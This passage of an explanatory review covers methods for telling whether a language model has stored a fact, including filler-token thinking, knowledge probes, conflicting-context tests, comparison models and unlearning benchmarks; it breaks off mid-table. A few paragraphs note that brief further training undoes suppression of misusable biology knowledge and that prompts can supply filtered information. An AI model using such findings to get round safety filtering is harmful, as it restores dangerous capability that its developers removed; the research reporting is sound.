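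Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so at least some of the gain came from the extra computation of processing more tokens. The filler contains no facts, so the model can't have inferred the answer from it, although it may have combined stored facts without writing them down. Filler never helped as much as real thinking, and on SimpleQA-Verified it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens.

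Real thinking also contains facts related to the question. Gekhman and colleagues used a language model to list those facts and removed any that repeated the question or explicitly gave its answer. Putting the list in the prompt with thinking off recovered most of the benefit of thinking. They call this factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ideas to mind in people.

Such a list raises the same problem as the note about the Arno, since the facts may help the model either retrieve the answer or infer it. The list may even contain the answer, because the filter removed only statements that connected the answer to the question. But the model wrote these facts itself, with nothing added by the experimenter. If it then answers correctly more often than it could by guessing, its weights must have held either the answer or enough to derive it. The model can also write false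 facts, and when it did, its final answer was more likely to be false too.

To show that a model can derive an answer by thinking, researchers need to know that it never read that answer. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on an invented system of categories. A real-world equivalent would be teaching it that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, but never that dogs are warm-blooded. They then trained it to think about what it had stored. It worked out such conclusions about as well as a model that had all the training documents in its prompt, and it did similarly well on a second invented system that it hadn't practiced thinking about. A right answer after thinking therefore doesn't prove that the weights held that answer as a separate fact.

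Reversals remained difficult. Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model on the names of fictional celebrities followed by descriptions, then gave it a description and asked for the name. The model failed without thinking, even with 16 attempts, but with thinking it sometimes succeeded by proposing a name, recalling that person's description and checking whether it matched. It still did much worse than when the training data was in the prompt, partly because its checks were unreliable.

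Some of the gains on WikiProfile's reverse questions may have arisen in the same way. Thinking improved GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. If GPT-5 found the band by going through possible bands and recalling their bassists, it derived the reverse fact from the forward one. However, Chaudhry and colleagues had taught their model to propose and check answers, so we can't assume that GPT-5 does so as often.

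A model that fails with thinking on may still have stored the fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step, and found that, by default, they didn't reason as well as they could when recalling facts. Models usually learn to reason by training on mathematics and code, where that instruction is unnecessary, and reasoning that helps with a proof may not help recall a stored name.

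### Deriving an answer without writing anything

Switching thinking off doesn't rule out derivation either. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this in two steps, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. They found substantial evidence that an indirect reference like this makes a model internally recall who or what it refers to, but only moderate evidence that strengthening this recall helps the model use what it knows about that person or thing. Evidence for the whole two-step process was also moderate. The results varied by type of question, and for some types the models appeared to use both steps in more than 80% of the prompts.

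In tests of multi-hop reasoning, a stored answer could mislead the experimenter. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles, but a model could also answer "the United States" because she is American. The paper therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer often appear together in training text, and questions whose answer a model might guess without considering the person. Correct answers to the remaining questions are better evidence that the model derived them, and they shouldn't count as stored facts.

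Models can't always take even one such step without writing it out. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model until it could give everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, then trained it to say whether the month was even-numbered. After 25,000 examples, it still failed on people outside those examples unless it wrote the month first. The models in their main experiments were small. GPT-4 and Llama 3 failed on similar questions in May 2024, but newer models may do better. An experimenter who suspects that a model derived its answer can test each premise separately. If a model gives Florence as Conti's birthplace but hasn't learned that Florence is the capital of Tuscany, it can't have combined that fact with a memory that he was born in Tuscany's capital.

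### Answers a model can rank but not produce

A model may also store enough about a fact to recognise the answer without ever producing it. An earlier study, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measures this by comparing the scores that correct and incorrect answers receive. For a question $q$, it pairs every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ and computes the share of pairs in which the correct one scores higher:

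$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a})\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is the scoring method. In BERT's list of likely birthplaces for Conti, Florence ranks above three of the four wrong cities, so $K_q$ is 0.75, whereas BERT received no credit for the question on LAMA. BERT could earn the same score by guessing from the name, so Gekhman and colleagues asked only about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which are harder to guess.

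They scored answers in two ways. External scores use the probabilities the model assigns to its output, including the probability that it calls a proposed answer true. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score ranks answers clearly better than any external score.

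Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. In all three models, the internal score measured more knowledge than the best external score. The gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers added the right answer to the list whenever it was missing, and for 9% of the questions the probe ranked it first although the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples.

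How surprising that 9% is depends on the number of wrong answers. If a question has $m$ different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is about 1% with 100 wrong answers and 9% with ten. The test also measures recognition, since the experimenter supplied the right answer. It can show that the model's activations help separate that answer from wrong ones, but not that any prompt would make the model produce it.

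Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may be recalled in the right context. Sampling the same question 1,000 times doesn't test this, because the prompt never changes. A model might never name Love and Money's bassist when asked without context, but name him on the first try when continuing the band's Wikipedia article.

### Memorised text in different surroundings

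If context can bring out a stored fact, we might expect a related document to help a model recall memorised text. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* with 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text. They gave three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the opening of each passage and measured the probability of the next 32 tokens. They presented the opening alone, after the most closely related document in a separate collection, or after the least related one.

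A passage counted as extractable if the model gave its exact 32-token continuation a log-probability above −16. That threshold is a chance of about one in nine million, or an average probability of about 0.61 per token. An attacker who sampled millions of answers would have a good chance of recovering such a passage. An exact run of 32 tokens is much harder to infer than the name of a city, so a change in its probability is more likely to reflect recall, unless the added document contains the same wording.

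Most of the extractable passages stayed extractable in all three conditions, and this stable group grew as the openings got longer. Nearly all the changes involved passages close to the threshold. An added document more often pushed these below the threshold than above it, but some passages were extractable only with an added document. A test that uses only the bare opening would miss those passages, though a small shift in probability is enough to make a borderline passage extractable.

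Related documents weren't generally good cues. With openings of 32 tokens, 318 of the passages were extractable from Llama 3 8B in at least one condition, and for 70% of those the related document made the continuation less likely than the unrelated one did. Giving the model more of the passage itself worked much better. With openings of 128 tokens, the number of extractable passages rose to 858. This fits the results from WikiProfile and the invented biographies, in which models recalled facts best when the prompt resembled the text they had learned from.

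Even the layout of the prompt affects how much memorisation a test detects. Satvaty and colleagues measured much less when they put the same openings inside the models' usual chat format, since the model then had to begin a reply instead of continuing the text. An experimenter who wants to know whether a chat model has stored a particular document should therefore also give it the document's opening as plain text, if the interface allows this.

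## What does a prompt that contradicts the model's memory reveal?

Text that helps a model recall an answer may also help it infer one. A false statement is less likely to do either, because it names a wrong answer. Suppose an experimenter asks a model where Conti was born and records its answer, "Florence". The experimenter then adds the false statement "Conti was born in Naples" to the prompt and asks again.

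| Answer after the false statement | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Florence | The added text didn't supply the answer, so the model had probably stored it, unless it guessed from the name |
| Naples | The model used the text, and it may or may not have stored the birthplace |
| Another city | The text disrupted the first answer, which may have been a stored fact or a guess |

If a model still outputs "Florence" after the prompt contradicts it, that is good evidence of storage, but a model can also repeat a guess despite a contradiction. GPT-2 XL confidently gave Japan as the country of Hirashima Hideyoshi, an invented person, and it might have done so even after a sentence calling him Brazilian. Running the same test on invented people shows how often guesses persist.

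The experimenter also needs the model's answer without the contradicting prompt. BERT ranked Rome first and Florence second as Conti's birthplace. If the prompt gave Rome, a model that was only guessing and ruled out Rome would answer Florence, and would appear to have known the answer.

A model that answers "Naples" may still have stored "Florence". It may have treated the statement as a correction or as part of a story, or just copied the last city in the prompt.

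### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions paired with passages and replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passage. For example, they changed a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, instead of Germany. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They mainly tested T5, a Google model they had trained further to answer questions from passages.

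The analysis included only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, which doesn't show that it could have answered them without the passage. If the model switched from "Germany" to "Taiwan" when the passage was changed, it might have been copying from the passage both times.

Longpre and colleagues summarise the results with a memorization ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

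where $p_o$ is the share of questions that still get the original answer and $p_s$ is the share that get the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers, which were common. Some of those were really the original answer in another form. For instance, the scoring didn't count "the astros" as "the Houston Astros".

For questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training, the ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. Larger models may have stored more of the answers or relied less on the passage. Longpre and colleagues then trained a model on passages with swapped answers, and its ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model had probably learned to rely on the passage rather than forgotten the answers, so a low ratio is poor evidence that a model hasn't stored something.

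The test also doesn't show when the model stored a fact. Before the extra training, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the question-answering training, but only 1.5% on those whose answers hadn't. Much of what the model remembered therefore seems to have come from that training rather than from its original training on general text. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) raises the same question about models that read several passages at once. Those models still showed 2% to 15% memorization when every passage was altered.

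### False capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, shortened the passage to one sentence. They put statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about the same country's capital, and combined 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

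Models gave the true capital more often when they were larger and when the country was common in the training text. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital from the prompt if it was a common name, such as Beijing, perhaps because they already linked it to another country. Longpre and colleagues had found the opposite when the substituted answers were people's names. Their model repeated famous names more often than obscure ones, at least on questions close to the training data.

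In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and added five other relations, such as who wrote a book. They also asked the questions without a false statement. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't recall any of the books' authors, so their acceptance of a false author doesn't show how they weigh memory against text. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the capitals, so a false capital usually did compete with a stored one.

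Larger models tended to give the stored answer more often (rank correlation 0.53), although the effect varied a lot between model families. The effect of country frequency met the researchers' criteria in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on much more text may store facts about even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, their frequency measure was based on general word counts and may not match Qwen3's training data.

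The result for Qwen3-14B has a simpler explanation. It gave the true capital in at most 2.4% of prompts at every level of frequency, so frequency could make almost no difference. But Qwen3-Base-14B, the version without chat training, gave the true capital about a quarter of the time for both the rarest and the most common countries, so the effect does seem to be absent in that model.

### How the wording changes the result

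Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital in 0% of prompts with the original question format, but in 95% when they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence of the form "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The model had clearly learned the capitals, but an experimenter who used only the original format would have found no sign of this. The abstract describes swings of up to 80 percentage points from phrasing alone, but the full results include this swing of 95. GPT-2 was much less sensitive, with swings of 7 to 16 points.

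Irrelevant text between the false statement and the question could also change the answer. With about 128 tokens of plant biology there, Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital in 93% of prompts, up from 29%. When the biology came before the false statement, the figure was only 41%. Passages that elaborated on the false claim made all 31 models follow it more often, by a median of 19 percentage points. The biology text consistently had this effect only in the larger Pythia models. In other families it sometimes had the opposite effect, and one Ministral model gave the false capital 39 points less often.

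Some models weren't responding to the meaning of the statement. Adding "not", as in "The capital of Poland is not London", barely changed how often Pythia 160M preferred the named city, from 96% of prompts to 97%, but Pythia 12B dropped from 51% to 9%. The small model was apparently repeating a city from the prompt, so its answers don't show that it had accepted a claim.

These results may not hold for the study's chat models in normal use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text without chat formatting. When they let the models write an answer, they stopped them after ten tokens, which leaves a reasoning model almost no room to think.

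### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting answers misses any change that leaves the model's top answer in place. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore compare the probabilities of all possible answers. For a question $q$ and a context $c$, the *persuasion score* is

$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid c,q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

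This is the KL divergence again, here between the model's answers with this context and its average answers over all the contexts in the experiment. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. The *susceptibility score* of the question is its average persuasion score, weighted by how often each context occurs:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q).$$

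Suppose an experiment uses two contexts equally often, one placing Conti's birth in Naples and the other in Florence, and that the model considers only those two cities. (The probabilities are invented.)

| Context | Probability of Florence | Probability of Naples | Persuasion score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Conti was born in Naples" | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.061 |
| "Conti was born in Florence" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.094 |
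| Average of the two | 0.80 | 0.20 | |

The score for the false statement is

$$0.65 \ln\frac{0.65}{0.80} + 0.35 \ln\frac{0.35}{0.20} \approx 0.061,$$

and the susceptibility is $(0.061 + 0.094)/2 \approx 0.077$ nats. For an invented composer, the model might instead give 95% to whichever city the prompt names. Its average would then be 50% for each city, and the susceptibility would be 0.495 nats, more than six times as high.

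In this example the model's top answer is Florence in both cases, so a count of answers would show no effect. But the true statement has the higher persuasion score, even though it only made the model more confident in the answer it already favoured. As Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, the score measures the size of a change but not its direction. The simplest version of their alternative measures the change in the probability of one chosen answer. If the model gives Naples 20% without any context, the false statement scores +0.15 for Naples and the true one −0.15. Other versions account for how close answers are to each other, so that moving a film rating from 1 to 4 counts as a shift towards 5.

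Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 relations, using both real and invented people, places and things. In the model they studied most closely, susceptibility was lower for names that were more common in the training text, as we would expect if the model had stored more about them. For a single question, though, low susceptibility could also mean that the model was guessing confidently from the name or that it ignores most contexts.

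### The same fact in different tasks

Researchers can also tell the model which source to use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first recorded what each model believed. Models tend to agree with whatever a yes/no question asserts, so the researchers counted a belief only if the model gave it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly.

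When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, contradictions made little difference. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer only from its own knowledge, it chose its earlier answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A test that used only plausible contradictions would have missed about two-thirds of the beliefs that GPT-5.2 had just expressed consistently.

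Stored knowledge also interfered with answering from the passage. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with passages that implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge than with passages that agreed with it.

The questions came from datasets in which each question has more than one acceptable answer, and the plausible contradictions were real alternatives. It's less surprising for a model to change its answer about whether to treat a toothache at home than about the capital of Poland. But settled facts aren't necessarily harder to override. Augenstein describes a study in which false contexts changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change over time. She also reports that models reject artificial contradictions more often than they reject documents found by real searches.

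If another language model scores the answers, its own stored knowledge can also affect the results. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4o had to compare an answer with a reference answer based on a false passage. Both answers said that a toothache can be treated at home, but GPT-4o marked the one it was scoring wrong for repeating the passage's dangerous advice.

### Separating memory and context inside the network

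Yu and colleagues also looked for parts of the network that favour one source. In Pythia 1.4B they found an attention head that promoted the true capital. Multiplying its contribution by −0.7 raised false capitals from 26% to 86.2% of answers and lowered true ones from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the head raised true capitals only to 50%.

The same change failed on CounterFact, the set of varied facts that Saynova and colleagues later re-examined. The model gave both the stored answer and the one in the prompt less often, and gave more invalid answers. The head mainly promoted geographical words, so it wasn't a general switch between memory and context. Fouilhé and colleagues also cite later work in which such heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

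Other researchers have represented the choice between memory and context as a single direction in the model's activations. This works for conflicts, but Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) found in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* that a single direction couldn't separate the two contributions when the sources agreed or complemented each other. A middle value along that direction, for example, could mean that both sources contributed or that neither did. They therefore used two perpendicular directions, one for each source, in three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

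To test the directions, Islam and colleagues adjusted the activations along them without telling the model which source to use. The model gave the same answer as it did under explicit instructions in 83% to 96% of cases. In 450 examples where a model had to work from supplied documents, weakening the memory direction reduced responses with made-up content from 243 to 202. They caution that this direction does not fully explain such errors.

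Strong alignment with the memory direction may suggest that an answer didn't come from the prompt, but the model could still have made the answer up rather than recalled it. Responses with made-up content aligned with this direction slightly more than other responses did, with an average share of 0.54 compared with 0.51.

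## Can a model that never learned the fact serve as a control?

A model that answers "Florence" after a note about the Arno may have recalled Conti's birthplace or inferred it from the river. The most direct way to find out is to give the same note and question to a comparison model that never learned where Conti was born but is otherwise as similar as possible to the target model. If the comparison model also answers "Florence", then the note, the name or a lucky guess is enough to produce the answer. Over many questions, its score measures how much cues (including any the experimenter hasn't noticed), guessing and general ability contribute together.

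Invented countries and input-only guessers only approximate this score, because questions about invented countries may be harder or easier to guess than the real ones, and a guesser may be weaker than the target. A comparison model answers the real questions and has abilities close to the target's, but someone has to train it.

### Training with and without a document

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues turned this comparison into a measurement in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They train many models $f_i$, each on a random part $S_i$ of a collection of documents. The counterfactual memorization of a document $x$ is

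$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \operatorname*{mean}_{i:\,x \in S_i} M(f_i, x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i:\,x \notin S_i} M(f_i, x),$$

where $M$ is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. The formula subtracts the average score of the models that never saw the document from the average score of those that did.

One set of models can provide controls for many documents. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three collections (web pages, news and Wikipedia). Each model saw a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 hadn't. For a news item printed entirely in capitals, the models that had seen it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than the models that hadn't. For an automated notice about stock options, the difference was only 4 points. The collection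 contained many near-copies of that notice, so models that hadn't seen it had seen others like it.

The models also correctly predicted 28% of tokens on web pages they had never seen, compared with 44% on pages from their training data. For Wikipedia, the figures were 50% and 66%. Most of their accuracy on the training text therefore did not depend on remembering the particular document.

A low score can have several causes, though. The hardest documents scored low because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them. And if hundreds of pages name Paris as the capital of France, each page will score close to zero, because a model trained without one of them still learns the fact from the others. To test whether a model has stored a fact, researchers have to leave out every document that states it.

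The formula also averages over many models, so it describes a way of training models more than any one of them, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). Their alternative needs only one model, provided that someone saved copies of it during training. They take the model's average score $\bar{Y}$ on a batch of training text just before and some time after it trained on that batch, and subtract the change over the same period on text it never trained on:

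$$\big(\bar{Y}^{\text{trained}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}}\big) - \big(\bar{Y}^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{after}} - \bar{Y}^{\text{untrained}}_{\text{before}}\big).$$

The earlier copy serves as the comparison model, and the second bracket removes the general improvement that comes from more training. This works only if the model would have improved equally on both sets of text had it trained on neither. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia and found that larger models memorised text more strongly and for longer. But the method estimates an average for a whole batch, so it can't show whether a model stored one particular fact.

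### Invented people

Researchers who invent the facts can decide which models learn them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of invented people, almost all the details were random and independent of one another. There were $200 \times 12 \times 28 = 67{,}200$ possible birth dates, and between about 100 and 1,000 options for details such as birth city and university. A model that had never read someone's biography would guess the birth date correctly about once in 67,200 tries, and the birth city at most about once in 100. With facts like these, the experimenter can calculate a comparison model's score without training the model.

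The city where a person works is an exception, because it depends on the employer. A model could do fairly well by always answering New York, where many of the employers are based. A model that recalled the employer might also derive the city from it. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts these biographies so that no fact follows from any other, which makes a correct answer evidence of recall rather than reasoning.

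A model trained only on biographies may not have learned to answer questions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the models also trained on questions about half of the people, which taught the format without revealing the tested answers. With one fixed biography per person, accuracy was 9.7% when the models trained on the biographies and questions one after the other, and 86.6% when they trained on both together. Both scores come from models trained on every biography, so a comparison model needs the same training schedule as the target and nearly the same text.

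### Invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues trained comparison models for *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for "unlearning", which means making a trained model forget something. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They then trained copies of two existing models, Llama 2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors, and trained other copies, called retain models, with 2, 10 or 20 authors left out. A retain model learns the style of the questions and what invented authors tend to be like, but is trained on nothing about the missing ones.

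Although the authors are invented, some answers are still guessable. Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to base each author's name on the place of birth, gender and year of birth, so the name can hint at all three. An early draft with 50 authors was more predictable. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with 1975 especially common, and book titles often included words like "echoes" and "whispers". The researchers made the final set more varied by choosing many of the details themselves. A retain model can learn any remaining patterns by training on the other authors, so its score includes guesses based on those patterns, whereas a model without this extra training could use only what it had already learned about names.

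The scoring method can also give credit to a model that never learned the fact. Maini and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the reference answer's words reproduced in the right order. Before the extra training, when neither model could have learned about the authors, Llama 2 scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. Afterwards they scored 0.98 and 0.87. One reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote the same sentence with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8 despite getting the genre wrong.

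They therefore also measured how strongly a model prefers the right answer to wrong ones, with a quantity they call the Truth Ratio:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat{a}} P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded correct answer, and the sum covers five wrong answers $\hat{a}$ written in the same style. The exponents adjust for the length of each answer. A low ratio means the model favours the correct answer.

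Maini and colleagues used a statistical test to compare two models' ratios across all the questions about the missing authors. When they compared a Llama model trained on material about 20 authors with one that wasn't, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$, so chance is a very poor explanation. The p-values were 0.77 to 0.99 when they compared retain models whose training left out different numbers of authors. The test detected whether a model had learned about the authors, and small differences in the rest of the training material had little effect on it.

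Deleting the fact from the target would be an easier way to make a comparison model, but none of the four simple unlearning methods in TOFU did this well. After unlearning facts about two authors, the models still differed clearly from the retain model. With more authors, some came close to it but lost other abilities, and some wrote gibberish. A model that writes gibberish may assign equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its Truth Ratio can match the retain model's even though it would be useless as a control. Later methods may leave the knowledge in place too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training can undo existing methods for suppressing what a model has learned.

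### Leaving real facts out of training

O'Brien and colleagues instead removed real facts before training began. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on either ordinary text or text without most documents about an area of biology that people could misuse. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities.

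The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. Three other language models had already tried the questions with only the options visible, and all three had answered 405 of them correctly.

| Questions | Unfiltered model (%) | Strictly filtered model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 that the other models answered from the options | 73.3 | 49.1 | 24.2 |
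| Remaining 868 | 43.2 | 34.7 | 8.5 |

On the remaining 868 questions, the filtered model still scored almost 10 points above the 25% expected by chance. Using its score instead of 25% as the guess rate in the earlier formula, $k = (a-g)/(1-g)$, lowers the estimated share of answers that the unfiltered model knew from 24% to 13%.

The filtered model's advantage over chance probably came largely from seeing the answer options. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and had the models score each answer separately, on a slightly different selection of questions, the filtered models performed at about chance. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, not far below the unfiltered model's 53%.

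The difference between the models was much larger on the 405 questions with revealing options. If those options gave away the answers to both models equally, filtering should have made little difference on these questions. The unfiltered model may have used its knowledge of the subject to spot the plausible option, which would fit Balepur and colleagues' finding that models recall facts about the options. But the 405 questions may instead cover facts that the unfiltered model had learned better than those in the other 868.

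The filtered models could also use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the abstracts. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This is a weakness in a safeguard, because someone could supply the missing information. But an elicitation experiment needs a control that can use the passage, because otherwise the control wouldn't show how much the passage reveals.

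### Did the cue help the target remember?

With a comparison model, researchers can return to the questions that a model answers correctly only when given a cue. They give both models every question with and without the cue and compare how much each improves. If $T$ is the target's score, $C$ is the comparison model's score, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the cue, the difference of differences is

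$$D = (T_1 - T_0) - (C_1 - C_0).$$

Suppose the cue raises the target's score from 0.50 to 0.80. The table gives two possible results for the comparison model. (All the scores are invented.)

| Comparison model without the cue | Comparison model with the cue | Its gain | Target's gain | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In the first case, a model without the facts gains slightly more from the cue than the target does, so the target's gain doesn't show extra recall. In the second, the cue barely helps a model without the facts, which leaves 0.25 of the target's gain unexplained. The cue may have helped the target recall facts that the bare questions didn't bring out. In both cases, the target scored 0.40 higher than the model without the facts when neither had the cue, which is separate evidence that the target had stored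 some of the facts.

This calculation relies on a version of the parallel trends assumption, that if the target had lacked the facts, the cue would have helped it as much as it helped the comparison model. That could easily be wrong. If the target has learned that the Arno runs through Florence and the comparison model hasn't, only the target can infer Conti's birthplace from the river. $D$ will then be positive even if Conti never appeared in the target's training data.

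A high starting score can hide a real effect, because a target that already scores 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. In the first row of the table, the comparison model started with 90 wrong answers out of 100, and the cue corrected a net 35 (39%). The target started with 50 wrong answers, and the cue corrected a net 30 (60%). The target gained more as a share of its initial errors, so the first result doesn't rule out extra recall. In the second row, the comparison model corrected only 6% of its errors, so the target gained more in both raw score and share of errors corrected.

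To deal with this, researchers can compare the models only on questions that both get wrong without the cue. If the cue then helps both models equally often, there is little reason to think it helped the target remember. Researchers also need many questions, because $D$ combines the random error of four scores. With 100 questions and the scores in the first row, $D$ would be uncertain by about 17 points either way if the four errors were independent.

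### What makes a comparison model a poor match

Cost is usually the first obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues did all their main training under a $476,000 computing contract, and a single model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips. They stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the biology test, so the models were weaker than other open models of the same size. Retraining a leading commercial model would cost far more, and outside researchers don't have its training data. They can use a smaller model as the control, but it may miss cues that the target can use. Asking the target about events after its training ended is a cheap substitute, because it can't have stored them, but those events may be easier or harder to guess than the facts under test.

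Two models trained on identical text can give somewhat different answers if their training starts from different random numbers. An experimenter with only one target model and one comparison model can't tell this variation from the effect of the missing fact, so training several of each is better.

Removing a fact completely is also hard. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that even after researchers filter out a question and retrain the model, a similar sentence may remain in French or broken English. Researchers might delete every page that says Conti was born in Florence but leave one that calls him "the Florentine". The comparison model could then learn his birthplace, and its higher score would make the target appear to store less knowledge than it does.

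Removing too much has the opposite effect, and an experimenter could mistake the target's inference for recall. On labelled documents, the word list used by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of those on the target subject. But only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on that subject, depending on the test set, so the filtered model also missed a good deal of ordinary biology. Similarly, if researchers removed Conti's birthplace by deleting everything about Florence, the comparison model might not know which city the Arno runs through, and would then fail to infer the answer from the note.

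## Can training a prompt, a probe or the model teach the answer it was meant to reveal?

When a plain question doesn't bring out an answer, researchers often try training. They may search for a better prompt, fit a probe (a small classifier) to the model's activations, or train the model on similar questions. All three methods need solved examples, so a right answer may come from those examples as well as from the model's original weights or the wording of the question. Few-shot examples in a prompt raise a similar problem, but training can use hundreds or thousands of examples.

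The usual precaution is to keep the tested facts out of the training data. An experimenter might train on the birthplaces of 1,000 other composers and then test on Conti's. The training can't supply his birthplace directly, but it can still teach that people with Italian names tend to come from a few Italian cities.

### Prompts that work on a model that knows nothing

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how much learned prompts gain in this way. A model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts these vectors directly until BERT does well on about 800 training facts for each relation. BERT's weights stay fixed, and none of the training facts appears in LAMA. OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA's T-REx questions, compared with 31.1% for the handwritten templates and 42.2%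 for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for ordinary tokens.

Zhong and colleagues then tested how well they could predict the answers without BERT. Always giving the most common training answer for the relation scored 17.3%. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

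They also replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers and trained new prompts for the resulting network. This network has stored no facts, so any success must come from the facts used to train the prompts. OptiPrompt still scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of the test, compared with 50.8% on the same questions with BERT's real weights. Nearly all of the 19.9% came from giving the most common answer.

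The results vary a lot between relations.

| Relation | Handwritten template (%) | OptiPrompt (%) | OptiPrompt on random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
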